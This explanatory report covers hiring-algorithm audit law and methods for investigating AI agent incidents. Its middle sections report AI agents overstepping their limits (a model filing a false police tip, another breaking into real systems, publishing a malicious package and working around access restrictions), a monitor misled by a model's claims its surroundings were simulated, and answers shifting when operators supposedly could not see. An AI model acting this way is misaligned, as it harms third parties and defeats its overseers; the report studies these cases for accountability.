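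The law gave DCWP little to enforce. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied. Discrimination claims go to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Relying on complaints probably did the most harm. Better-trained staff would have found more faults in the 32 published audits but would still have missed employers that published nothing.

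### What changed in 2026

DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

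Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. The department also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale expects more data-driven investigations and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes address the shortage of expertise, but employers still decide whether Local Law 144 applies to them.

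A separate law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. It doesn't change private employers' duties. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants but not to audit the tools, although courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases.

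### The case for and against a simple number

The impact ratio is easy to calculate and requires neither access to the model nor a record of which applicants would have been good at the job. The formula is the same for every employer, whereas a lender explaining a credit score with SHAP can choose a baseline that suits it. Outsiders can also check the arithmetic if the employer publishes the counts. Gerchick and colleagues could find so many faults only because the law required employers to publish some information.

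Pooled audits also have a practical justification. At a DCWP hearing, the payroll company ADP argued that separate audits of the same tool would burden small and medium-sized businesses. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law may do good by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

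People may wrongly treat the number as proof that a tool is fair. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing.

Publishing an unfavourable ratio can also be riskier than hiding it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. But a strict minimum of 0.8 would penalise the employer in the first example for a difference of two people, and would give employers another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them.

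The ratio would be more useful as a reason to investigate. If it were low and the interval narrow, DCWP could ask for the employer's own data and for evidence that the tool predicts job performance. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, to stop them from withholding bad results. Registration would work only if employers could no longer exempt themselves, so Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

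## Investigating an AI agent that sent a false police tip

New York's law lets employers decide whether their hiring software needs an audit. AI developers have at least as much control after an AI agent does something it shouldn't, because they often hold the only full record of what happened.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), but it had no such information. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

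Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the agent sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police objected to the delay. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip, which better monitoring would shorten, and the time it then took to report it, which a reporting deadline would shorten.

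Two days later the company published a report on this and similar events, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

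Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. That explanation fits the false tip poorly, since the published accounts mention no obstacle. A model told to carry out a task on any page it lands on may fill in whatever form is there.

### What outsiders could check

The police could confirm part of the story from their own records. They found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. This supports Anthropic's description of the impact as minimal, at least in this case, although the website's spam marking stopped the tip rather than any action by Anthropic. The police can't tell from these records what instructions Claude had, what it wrote before submitting the form or how many other forms it submitted elsewhere.

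Almost everything else in the report rests on Anthropic's word. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company doesn't say how many incidents occurred, how many transcripts it reviewed or what the rate was. It also withholds the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding names, but they don't explain the missing totals, since publishing those would expose nobody.

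Another 2026 incident shows why a total is useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. These numbers give a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Nobody can calculate a rate for false police tips, so an outsider can't tell whether the event in Philadelphia was common or extremely rare.

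### Saving records before they disappear

Computer crime investigators have long collected the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt that rule to AI systems by ranking nine kinds of record from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

| Order | Record | What limits its recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internal activity in the chip's memory | New requests overwrite it almost at once |
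| 2 | The full text in front of the model | It usually vanishes with the request unless someone logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool commands in transit | Someone must already be recording |
| 4 | The working memory of the host computer | Few tools can interpret it |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Nobody may have switched logging on |
| 6 | The document store the system searches | It changes as people add and remove documents |
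| 7 | The agent's saved actions and memory | Some agent software doesn't keep them |
| 8 | The model's weights | They are stable, but outsiders can't reach them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of training | They usually stay with the developer |

The top four items in the ranking are mostly unavailable unless somebody set up recording before the incident. The bottom two last longest and are often the most informative about the cause, but the people harmed almost never have them. The order is only a guide. For example, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days and rarely edits its document store should save the logs first, wherever they rank.

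As with the Tesla snapshot, a checksum can show whether anyone has altered saved weights or datasets. A document store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so the investigator has to save a dated copy, which captures only one moment.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Outsiders could then prove which version of a model was running, but no such mechanism is in general use. The Philadelphia police didn't know that an AI had written the tip until Anthropic told them, and they still depend on the company for the model's name.

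### What each investigator can conclude

The table applies the four phases of the process (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) to an agent that submitted a false form. In Philadelphia, Anthropic had the first two roles because it had built the model and was running it.

| | Developer | Business running the agent | Recipient of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Everything, including weights and training data | Prompts, logs, tool calls and document store | The form, its timing and any version the provider states |
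| Preserve | Signed copies of weights and data | Dated copies of anything that changes | Dated transcripts, with an early request for more |
| Analyse | Compare model versions, trace behaviour to training data | Match logs to actions, replay the parts it controls | Probe the current model or an imitation of it |
| Report | A causal account | A partial account of the cause | The behaviour, with little about its cause |

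Even the developer's methods can suggest a cause but not prove it. Techniques that trace behaviour to particular training data are approximate for large models, and outsiders struggle to reproduce them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also tell investigators to consider whether nothing was attacked or broken. That is the most likely explanation in the Philadelphia case, because the instructions alone could have produced the tip.

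The proposed process grades every claim in a report by the level of access behind it. In an invented example of a corrupted financial assistant, the finding about poisoned training data gets high confidence, and the outwardly observed behaviour gets low confidence because the model has since changed. But limited access doesn't always mean low certainty. The police had the lowest level of access and could still be sure that a false tip had reached their website. A grade is more useful if it reflects the evidence for the particular claim. The process is a first proposal, and nobody has yet evaluated it across multiple real investigations.

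### Searching millions of transcripts

Investigators usually work from a transcript, which lists everything the agent wrote, each action it took and each result it received. In one incident that Anthropic studied, a transcript contained 1,881 actions. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts like this, so investigators use software to find the relevant passages.

Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, saves each test run as a structured log of messages, tool calls, settings and scores, which an investigator can step through. A companion program, Inspect Scout, searches many logs at once, either for a fixed pattern such as a web address or by prompting a language model with a question. Docent, a similar tool from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, uses a language model to read each transcript and flag passages that seem to match a behaviour the user has described in ordinary language.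 The user can then group the results and refine the description.

A careful search with any of these tools goes roughly as follows:

1. Write down what counts as the event, with borderline examples. "Submitted a form containing invented facts" will find different cases from "deceived someone".
2. Use a cheap filter to discard transcripts that can't contain it.
3. Have an AI reader examine the rest and quote the passage behind each label.
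4. Have people label a sample without seeing the AI's answers, and compare.

Anthropic's searches show how much depends on the second step. In July 2026, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents of Claude breaking into real systems. In a September assessment, it disclosed that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other case as severe.

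The second search did find all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how many it would miss. A search that catches only half of all incidents has about a 6% chance of catching all four. The four were also known in advance and may be easier to spot than any that remain. A stronger test would be to plant realistic invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

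The definition in the first step also matters. According to Rijo, Anthropic looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins and only later for milder ones. This order was sensible, but it may help explain why the police learned about the web form so late.

### Checking an AI reader against people

Suppose two people carefully label 200 transcripts and agree that 20 of them contain a false submission. An AI reader flags 24 transcripts, including 16 of those 20.

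| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with the people | 188 ÷ 200 | 94% |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 16 ÷ 24 | 67% |
| Share of real cases found (recall) | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) | 0.69 |

The 94% agreement is the highest figure but the least informative. Most transcripts contain no false submission, so a reader that never flagged anything would still agree with the people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, here 80.4%. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The recall figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 20 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

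The human labels also need checking. If two trained people often disagree about what counts as a false submission, the definition is too vague, and the AI's agreement with either of them doesn't mean much. An opposing expert should get the written definition, both people's original labels and the final score.

An AI reader can also make a mistake that a random sample might not reveal. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the break-ins. They missed the worst one, where the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. An investigator could guard against this by running the reader again on the actions alone and examining the transcripts where the two labels differ.

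### Written reasoning as evidence of a cause

The investigation of that worst incident is the best-documented attempt so far to find out why an agent acted as it did. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to steal a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model went online, registered an email account and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these firms leaked a password, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

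Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and in this transcript Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took those statements largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

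The first account would have been persuasive in court because it was simple, came from the people who knew the system best, and quoted the model's own words. But a model's written reasoning is more text from the same model and can leave out whatever actually caused the action, so Anthropic's researchers ran further tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Show fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the incident, the model's reasoning clearly did so about 1% of the time |
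| Stop the transcript and ask whether real harm is possible | 13% of answers acknowledged it, and 27% when the question promised that operators wouldn't see the answer |
| Add signs that the internet is real, just before the model commits to its plan | Mentions that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way |
| State outright that the host is on the live internet | The model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
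| Remind the model which systems it may touch | It stopped 90% of the time straight after the reminder, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier |

Some of the gap between 79% and 1% in the first result must come from how the answers were obtained. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question about whether the evidence was real, while the original model mentioned the matter only when it happened to come up.

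The third test is better evidence because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect on the model's behaviour. If the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious, but it didn't. The fourth test limits this conclusion, since an unambiguous statement did stop the original plan. Together, the tests support the fairly narrow finding that a plain statement that the harm was real mostly deterred the model, but hints did not. They don't establish that the model "knew" it was attacking real systems. A court should be wary of an expert who says it did, because jurors will hear that as a claim about guilt.

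### When replays differ

One problem with replaying an incident is that the same starting point can lead to a different outcome, because a model's outputs are partly random. In another of the incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into outside accounts, then stopped after identifying its surroundings as real. When researchers reran it from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the recorded run had made the model look safer than it was.

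A fact-finder should therefore rely on the log for what the agent did and on reruns for what it tends to do. A company can't disprove an event by showing that it didn't recur in 20 replays, because an event that occurs in 5% of runs will be absent from all 20 about 36% of the time.

Reruns also happen under artificial conditions. For the longer ones, Anthropic used another Claude model to invent the responses of websites and tools. Most started partway through a transcript that already contained bad behaviour, which the model may have just continued. An AI grader then decided whether each rerun counted as harmful. Anthropic rightly considers comparisons between conditions more trustworthy than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both.

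It is even harder to say whether newer models would do the same. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were correct. The drop suggests an improvement, but the 30% figure doesn't measure how often they would attack real companies.

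A much simpler experiment would help a lot to explain the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic could copy the web page to a private server and run Haiku 4.5 on it 200 times with the original instructions, then 200 times with an added line forbidding it to submit forms about real events. If the tips disappeared in the second set, the main fault would lie in how the company wrote the task.

### Reading the model's internal activity

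White-box access offers another way to check a model's statements about itself. Anthropic used two tools on the Mythos 5 transcript. A natural language autoencoder turns the model's internal activity at a given moment into a paragraph of text, and the template lens scores how closely that activity resembles the activity that normally precedes a particular word. The results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

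The autoencoder's output can include invented details, and the template lens gives scores only for single words. The researchers treat the results as meaningful when both tools point to the same idea. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that translating internal activity into text is proving workable and that the company's monitors already use such tools. He added that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

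The same limit should apply in court. An expert could use a reading of internal activity to decide what to test next, or to support a finding that reruns had already established. To rely on the reading alone, the expert would need to know how often the method is wrong when tested on models whose hidden motives researchers already knew, for instance because they had trained the models to have them.

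Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a weak reason, since PCAST rejected the same argument from firearms examiners and written reasoning had misled the company in July. However, Anthropic has published the complete Mythos 5 transcript, so an outside expert can dispute the company's reading of any action. To repeat the reruns, the expert would still need access to the same version of the model without its usual safeguards.

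### What EU regulators can demand

An outsider who can't persuade a company to share its records needs a legal power to obtain them. The EU's AI Act contains several such powers, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments agreed in 2026, has delayed some of the most useful ones.

| Article | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
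| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 74 | National authorities can see the documentation and the training and test data of high-risk systems, and in some cases the source code | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it | Since 2 August 2026 |

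Articles 73 and 74 will take full practical effect later than their official dates suggest. Both depend largely on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules that decide this have moved to 2027 and 2028, along with the logging duty. Until then, an authority may have the power to request records that nobody was required to keep.

After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, but forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This rule would have helped in several of the earlier cases. Under Article 74, an authority can get source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. This resembles the New Jersey court's demand for a particular need, except that Article 74 gives the code to the authority rather than to the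 injured person.

Article 92 gives regulators their strongest power over companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because it covers the underlying models whether or not anyone uses them for a high-risk purpose. The AI Office can demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office can use this power only to judge compliance when the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate very large-scale risks.

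None of this would have revealed the false tip. It happened in the United States, and the system was probably not high-risk. A web form submission marked as spam also falls well short of the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers harms such as death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The powers also belong to regulators, so a person whom an agent had falsely accused of murder could complain to an authority but couldn't use these articles to read the log.

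### Company investigators and embedded assessors

For now, most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies themselves. Self-investigation has advantages. Nobody outside Anthropic could have searched 481 million transcripts, and the company chose to correct its July account publicly. But it also chose which incidents to study in depth, wrote the definitions, built the AI graders and decided how much to publish. The people best able to explain the system work for the company with the most to lose, as did the Fujitsu engineer who vouched for Horizon.

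Preparing for outside scrutiny led Anthropic to find the transcripts its July search had missed. It found them while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside assessors work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* describes Anthropic's arrangement, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's.

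| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

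Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This overstates the assessors' independence, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas a company that disliked its assessors' findings could decline to renew their agreement. OpenAI's use of four organisations offers some protection, since they can check one another, but an agreed scope may exclude the records most needed to investigate an incident.

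A court should look most closely at the redactions. Some are justified, because a report on a break-in may contain passwords, describe an unfixed weakness or identify victims. But "confidential information" can also cover the number of failed tests or the date a manager first heard of a problem. The reader sees only that something is missing. Assessors could address much of this by stating how many passages the company removed, why each was removed and whether any removal affects their conclusions. A judge could then decide whether to require the full version under a protective order.

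AISI was in a different position because it ran its hacking exercise itself and had its own record of all 43 runs. It could publish its findings in August without waiting for Anthropic, whose assessment followed in October alongside a further independent report from the institute. AISI also had to explain why it had chosen to leave the internet connection on, which it no longer does as standard. Because both investigators had the transcripts and each had a different reason to be defensive, readers had a better chance of learning about both the model's behaviour and the faults in the test.

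## A report format that shows uncertainty and can be tested

AISI and Anthropic could check each other's accounts because both had the transcripts. In most disputes, the other side starts with only a written report and must decide from it whether the finding is worth challenging. Forensic laboratories have spent years working out what such a report should contain, and much of their guidance also applies to evidence about AI.

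### What forensic standards require

ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) covers reports on how strongly a finding supports one account of events over another. ENFSI is a network of European forensic laboratories, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes plans to introduce the approach in nearly sixty of them. The guideline has four requirements:

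- **Balance:** the expert weighs the findings against at least two competing accounts, usually one from each side.
- **Logic:** the expert gives the probability of the findings if each account is true, not the probability that an account is true.
- **Robustness:** the conclusion can withstand cross-examination, and the expert can explain the data or experience behind it.
- **Transparency:** a reader can follow the reasoning from the findings to the conclusion.

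An expert who cannot name a second possible explanation for the findings may describe them but must not say how strong they are as evidence. This rule would improve many AI incident reports, because an investigator who considers only one explanation will usually find something that fits it. Even when an expert names two explanations, both can be false. For example, one side might blame a corrupted document and the other a model update, when the real cause was an instruction hidden in a client's email.

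ENFSI also wants experts to write down, before an examination, the possible results and how probable each would be under each account. This makes it harder to adjust expectations to fit the result. If the expert already knows the result, a colleague who hasn't seen it can do this step.

In June 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the interpretation and reporting parts of its forensic standard. ISO 21043-4 (2025) requires examiners to specify the competing accounts before the analysis and to justify any later change. They must also record the known limitations of their methods and may not answer questions about guilt or innocence.

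The reporting part, ISO 21043-5 (2025), is weaker on limitations. They "should" appear in the report or an appendix, but a laboratory can leave them out if it notes in the report that they are available and supplies them on request. A lawyer who doesn't know what the limitations are may not realise they are worth requesting. Any limitation that could change the finding should be on the report's first page.

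ENFSI's worked examples include DNA, glass and footwear marks, which an examiner can usually preserve and examine again. An AI agent may behave differently each time it runs, so a report on an agent also has to give the other side the means to repeat the test.

### Four layers

A report on AI behaviour could combine these requirements in four layers, each giving the evidence for the one above.

| Layer | Contents | Main reader |
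|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | One sentence giving the result, what it supports and what it does not prove | Judge, juror or official |
| 2. Test | What the investigator did, the counts, their range of error, and how often the method is wrong on known cases | Lawyers |
| 3. Alternatives | Every other plausible explanation, with the evidence for and against it or a statement that nobody tested it | Lawyers and experts |
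| 4. Records | Everything needed to rerun the test | Opposing expert |

The first layer of the report contains an opinion, and the second contains the observations behind it. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* (Cunha, Petaros and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same separation for reports on human remains, so that another expert can accept the observations and still reach a different opinion.

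### A specimen with invented numbers

The specimen returns to the financial assistant that makes an unauthorised transaction. Every detail and number in it is invented.

On 3 March the assistant moved €40,000 of a client's money into a fund without approval. Its log shows that it had just retrieved document D, a brochure that someone had added to its data store two weeks earlier. An investigator restores a copy of the system to the moment before the client's last message and connects it to a dummy bank. She then runs 200 replays with D in the data store and 200 with a harmless brochure of the same length in its place.

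Before starting, the investigator writes down the number of replays and what counts as an unauthorised transaction. Two people then label the outcomes without knowing which replays included D.

The test replaces D with the harmless brochure because deleting D would also shorten the model's input, which might itself change the model's behaviour. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) includes this kind of substitution among four ways to test whether something in an agent's history caused its behaviour.

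The assistant makes an unauthorised transaction in 14 of the 200 replays with D and in 1 of the 200 without it.

| Finding for a judge | Misleading version |
|---|---|
| "The replays support document D as a contributing cause of the 3 March transaction but do not prove that it caused it: the assistant made an unauthorised transaction in 14 of 200 replays with D and in 1 of 200 without it." | "Testing confirmed that document D caused the transaction by making the assistant 14 times more likely to act without authority." |

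The ratio of 14 is calculated correctly, but it depends on a single transaction in the second group. A second such transaction would have halved the ratio to 7. The 95% interval, calculated as for the hiring audits, runs from about 2 to about 100. The misleading version leaves out the counts, so a reader can't tell that the assistant behaved properly in 93% of the replays with D. It also uses the word "confirmed", which makes a result about replays into a claim about 3 March.

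The other side could mislead just as easily by announcing that "D had no effect in 93% of tests". The assistant also behaved properly in 99.5% of the replays without D, and the evidence is the difference between the two groups. If D had no effect, 15 transactions would split this unevenly less than once in 1,000 such tests.

The second and third layers of the specimen might read as follows.

| Part of the report | Content |
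|---|---|
| Rate with D | 14 of 200, or 7% (95% interval about 4% to 11%) |
| Rate without D | 1 of 200, or 0.5% (about 0.1% to 3%) |
| Difference | 6.5 percentage points (about 3 to 11) |
| Error rate of the replay method on incidents with a known cause | Unknown |
| Alternative: a model update | The version had not changed for six weeks |
| Alternative: a hidden instruction in the client's messages | Two people read all the messages and found none |
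| Alternative: a weak check on the transaction tool | The same check was in place in all 400 replays, so they cannot show its effect |
| Alternative: poisoned training data | Nobody tested this, because the supplier did not provide the data |

The intervals cover only chance variation between replays. They don't account for important ways the replays may have differed from the real event.

### Why the result does not prove what happened on 3 March

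The replays are good evidence that D can contribute to unauthorised transactions, because the rate rose when the investigator changed only the document. They also suggest how many of these transactions depended on D. If the true rates are 7% and 0.5%, at least 13 of every 14 unauthorised transactions in the first group would not have happened without it.

A lawyer would overstate the result by claiming a 93% chance that D caused the actual transaction. The ratio between the rates could be as low as about 2, in which case D might have made the difference in only about half of the cases. The calculation also assumes that the replays match the conditions on 3 March. If the log had shown that the assistant never opened D that day, the result would be irrelevant to the transaction, however large the difference between the groups.

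D could also be one of several necessary causes. The weak check on the transaction tool was present in every replay, and a better check might have stopped all 15 transactions. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, similarly cautions that a change can prevent a failure without correcting its earliest cause. Blocking the transaction tool would have protected the client without revealing who put D in the data store.

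The result also depends on when the replay starts. Suppose D had influenced the assistant a week earlier, leading it to save a note recommending the fund. Replacing D just before the last message would leave that note in place, and the test would understate D's total effect. To measure the total effect, the investigator would have to start the replay before the assistant first read D.

Even experts who agree on the facts may name different causes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compared two rules for identifying the cause in a simulated chain of four steps. One selects the step where the outcome became settled, and the other selects the step whose own action made the most difference. The results differed in 52 of 60 runs. In the specimen, the first rule might select the call to the transaction tool and the second the retrieval of D. Both answers would be reasonable,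 so the report has to state which question it answers.

### Why the specimen gives no likelihood ratio

ENFSI would expect the expert to express the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio, or in words based on one. Here, the ratio is the probability of the 14-to-1 result if D affects the assistant, divided by its probability if D does not. The first probability depends on how large an effect the expert assumes.

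If the expert assumes exactly the rates observed, 7% and 0.5%, the ratio is just over 1,000. If the expert instead assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test, the ratio is about 26. On ENFSI's scale, the first is "strong support" and the second is "moderate support", although the data are the same.

*Current state*, a review of evidence about how DNA gets onto objects, notes that the UK regulator's code lets experts assess the strength of evidence in words rather than numbers where appropriate. For replays, the counts and intervals are safer than a single ratio or a verbal assessment because they don't depend on an assumed effect. An expert who gives a ratio should show how it changes with the assumed effect, as ENFSI recommends.

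### What the other side must receive

| Item | What the other side can do with it |
|---|---|
| The incident log, including the full text in front of the model, with checksums | Confirm that the assistant retrieved D and that nobody has altered the log |
| A dated copy of the data store, with its history of changes | Find out who added D, and look for other suspect documents |
| The same model version, or guaranteed access to it, with its settings | Run new replays |
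| The surrounding software, the dummy bank and the random seeds | Check that the replays resemble the real system |
| The test plan, with its date and any later changes | See whether the investigator changed the rules after seeing results |
| All 400 transcripts and both people's labels | Recount the transactions and dispute borderline cases |
| Trial runs and abandoned runs | Find out whether the investigator reported only the most favourable test |
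| Step-by-step instructions for the rerun | Repeat the test without the investigator's help |

Many companies won't have all this. Mahale grades records by what they make possible, from listing an agent's steps in sequence to rerunning one step with a change. Most monitoring software already supports the first, but according to Mahale, the EU's AI Act does not require records good enough for the second.

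The other side also needs evidence that a restored system behaves like the original, and matching checksums aren't enough to show this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system that included a tool designed to fail at random. They restored exact copies and compared them with the original run. The copies behaved differently in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when it failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, every copy matched.

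Five copies of each state had agreed every time, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. This is why the investigator should compare an unaltered replay with the original log. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final result of the task never changed, so it doesn't show how often such differences would matter in a real case.

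An exact match may be impossible for a model that runs on a supplier's servers. Mahale cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, produced 80 different answers. The calculations varied slightly with how many other requests the server was handling. When an exact match is impossible, the investigator can compare only how often each outcome occurs, which takes many replays.

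### Length, cost and secrecy

A judge can start with the one-sentence finding and read further only if someone disputes it. This order responds to a reasonable concern that four layers will make the main point hard to find, since the apartment-price experiments found that extra detail can distract people. Cunha and colleagues similarly put long tables in an appendix and let laboratories keep the detailed chain of custody in the case file. But a company could use an appendix to hide an awkward fact. In the specimen, the untested check on the transaction tool must stay in the main report because it could change who is responsible.

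Replays cost money, and someone who can afford only 20 might see no unauthorised transaction and wrongly claim to have disproved the finding. A court could order the party relying on the replays to pay for a reasonable number chosen by the other side.

Some tests take less work. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps an agent's earlier steps fixed, changes the model's input text at one decision, and compares what the model does next. In the specimen, this would show whether D makes the assistant more likely to call the transaction tool, but not whether the transaction would go through.

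A supplier can protect its model by running the other side's replays on its own computers, and a protective order can cover the logs. The supplier would then see which explanations the other side was testing, so a neutral technician might have to run the replays instead. Clients' financial records are harder to protect. Removing names and account numbers changes the text the model reads, so the investigator would have to check that the assistant still behaves the same way with the edited text.

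### When the supplier has retired the model

If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the other side could still recount the transactions from the saved transcripts, but could not use them to test a different explanation.

Storage space is a weak reason to delete an old version, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the old version again is harder, because it may need old software and particular chips. Mahale warns that even a system that repeats its answers exactly may stop doing so after a change of chip or software version. The supplier should therefore keep the software along with the weights, and test the restored system against old transcripts.

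The AI Act's retention periods don't solve this problem. Mahale points out that providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only "at least six months", and that even these duties are not yet fully in force. Neither duty requires providers to keep a working copy of the model. A client who discovered a loss after seven months might get a full description of the assistant but no record of what it did.

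A better rule would make suppliers keep each version for as long as someone could bring a claim over its actions, and longer once a dispute begins. That would burden small companies that update their models every week, so they might keep only the changes between versions. If a supplier retires a model after learning of a dispute, a court should hesitate to let the supplier rely on replays the other side can no longer repeat.

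### Weak findings in a standard format

A standard format can make weak evidence look scientific. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* gives an example in which most examiners, using a standard scale, chose "strong support" for the claim that two photographs showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio for that pair was about 27, which is only "moderate support" under ENFSI's guideline.

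Following a standard doesn't prove that a method works. ISO requires methods to be suitable for their intended use, but only recommends supporting them with validation studies. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) favour a stricter approach that uses methods validated under real casework conditions.

For AI agents, that evidence is still limited. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best language models, when asked to read a transcript and name the step that caused a failure, were right only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. An investigator could still fill in all four layers using an answer this unreliable. Shah instead changes a step and reruns the agent, much as in the specimen, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated this method only on two artificial models.

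The specimen must therefore state that the error rate of its method is unknown. Researchers could measure it with a validation study on test systems with planted causes. Until they do, a court could treat the replays as evidence about D without accepting that the method reliably finds the causes of incidents.

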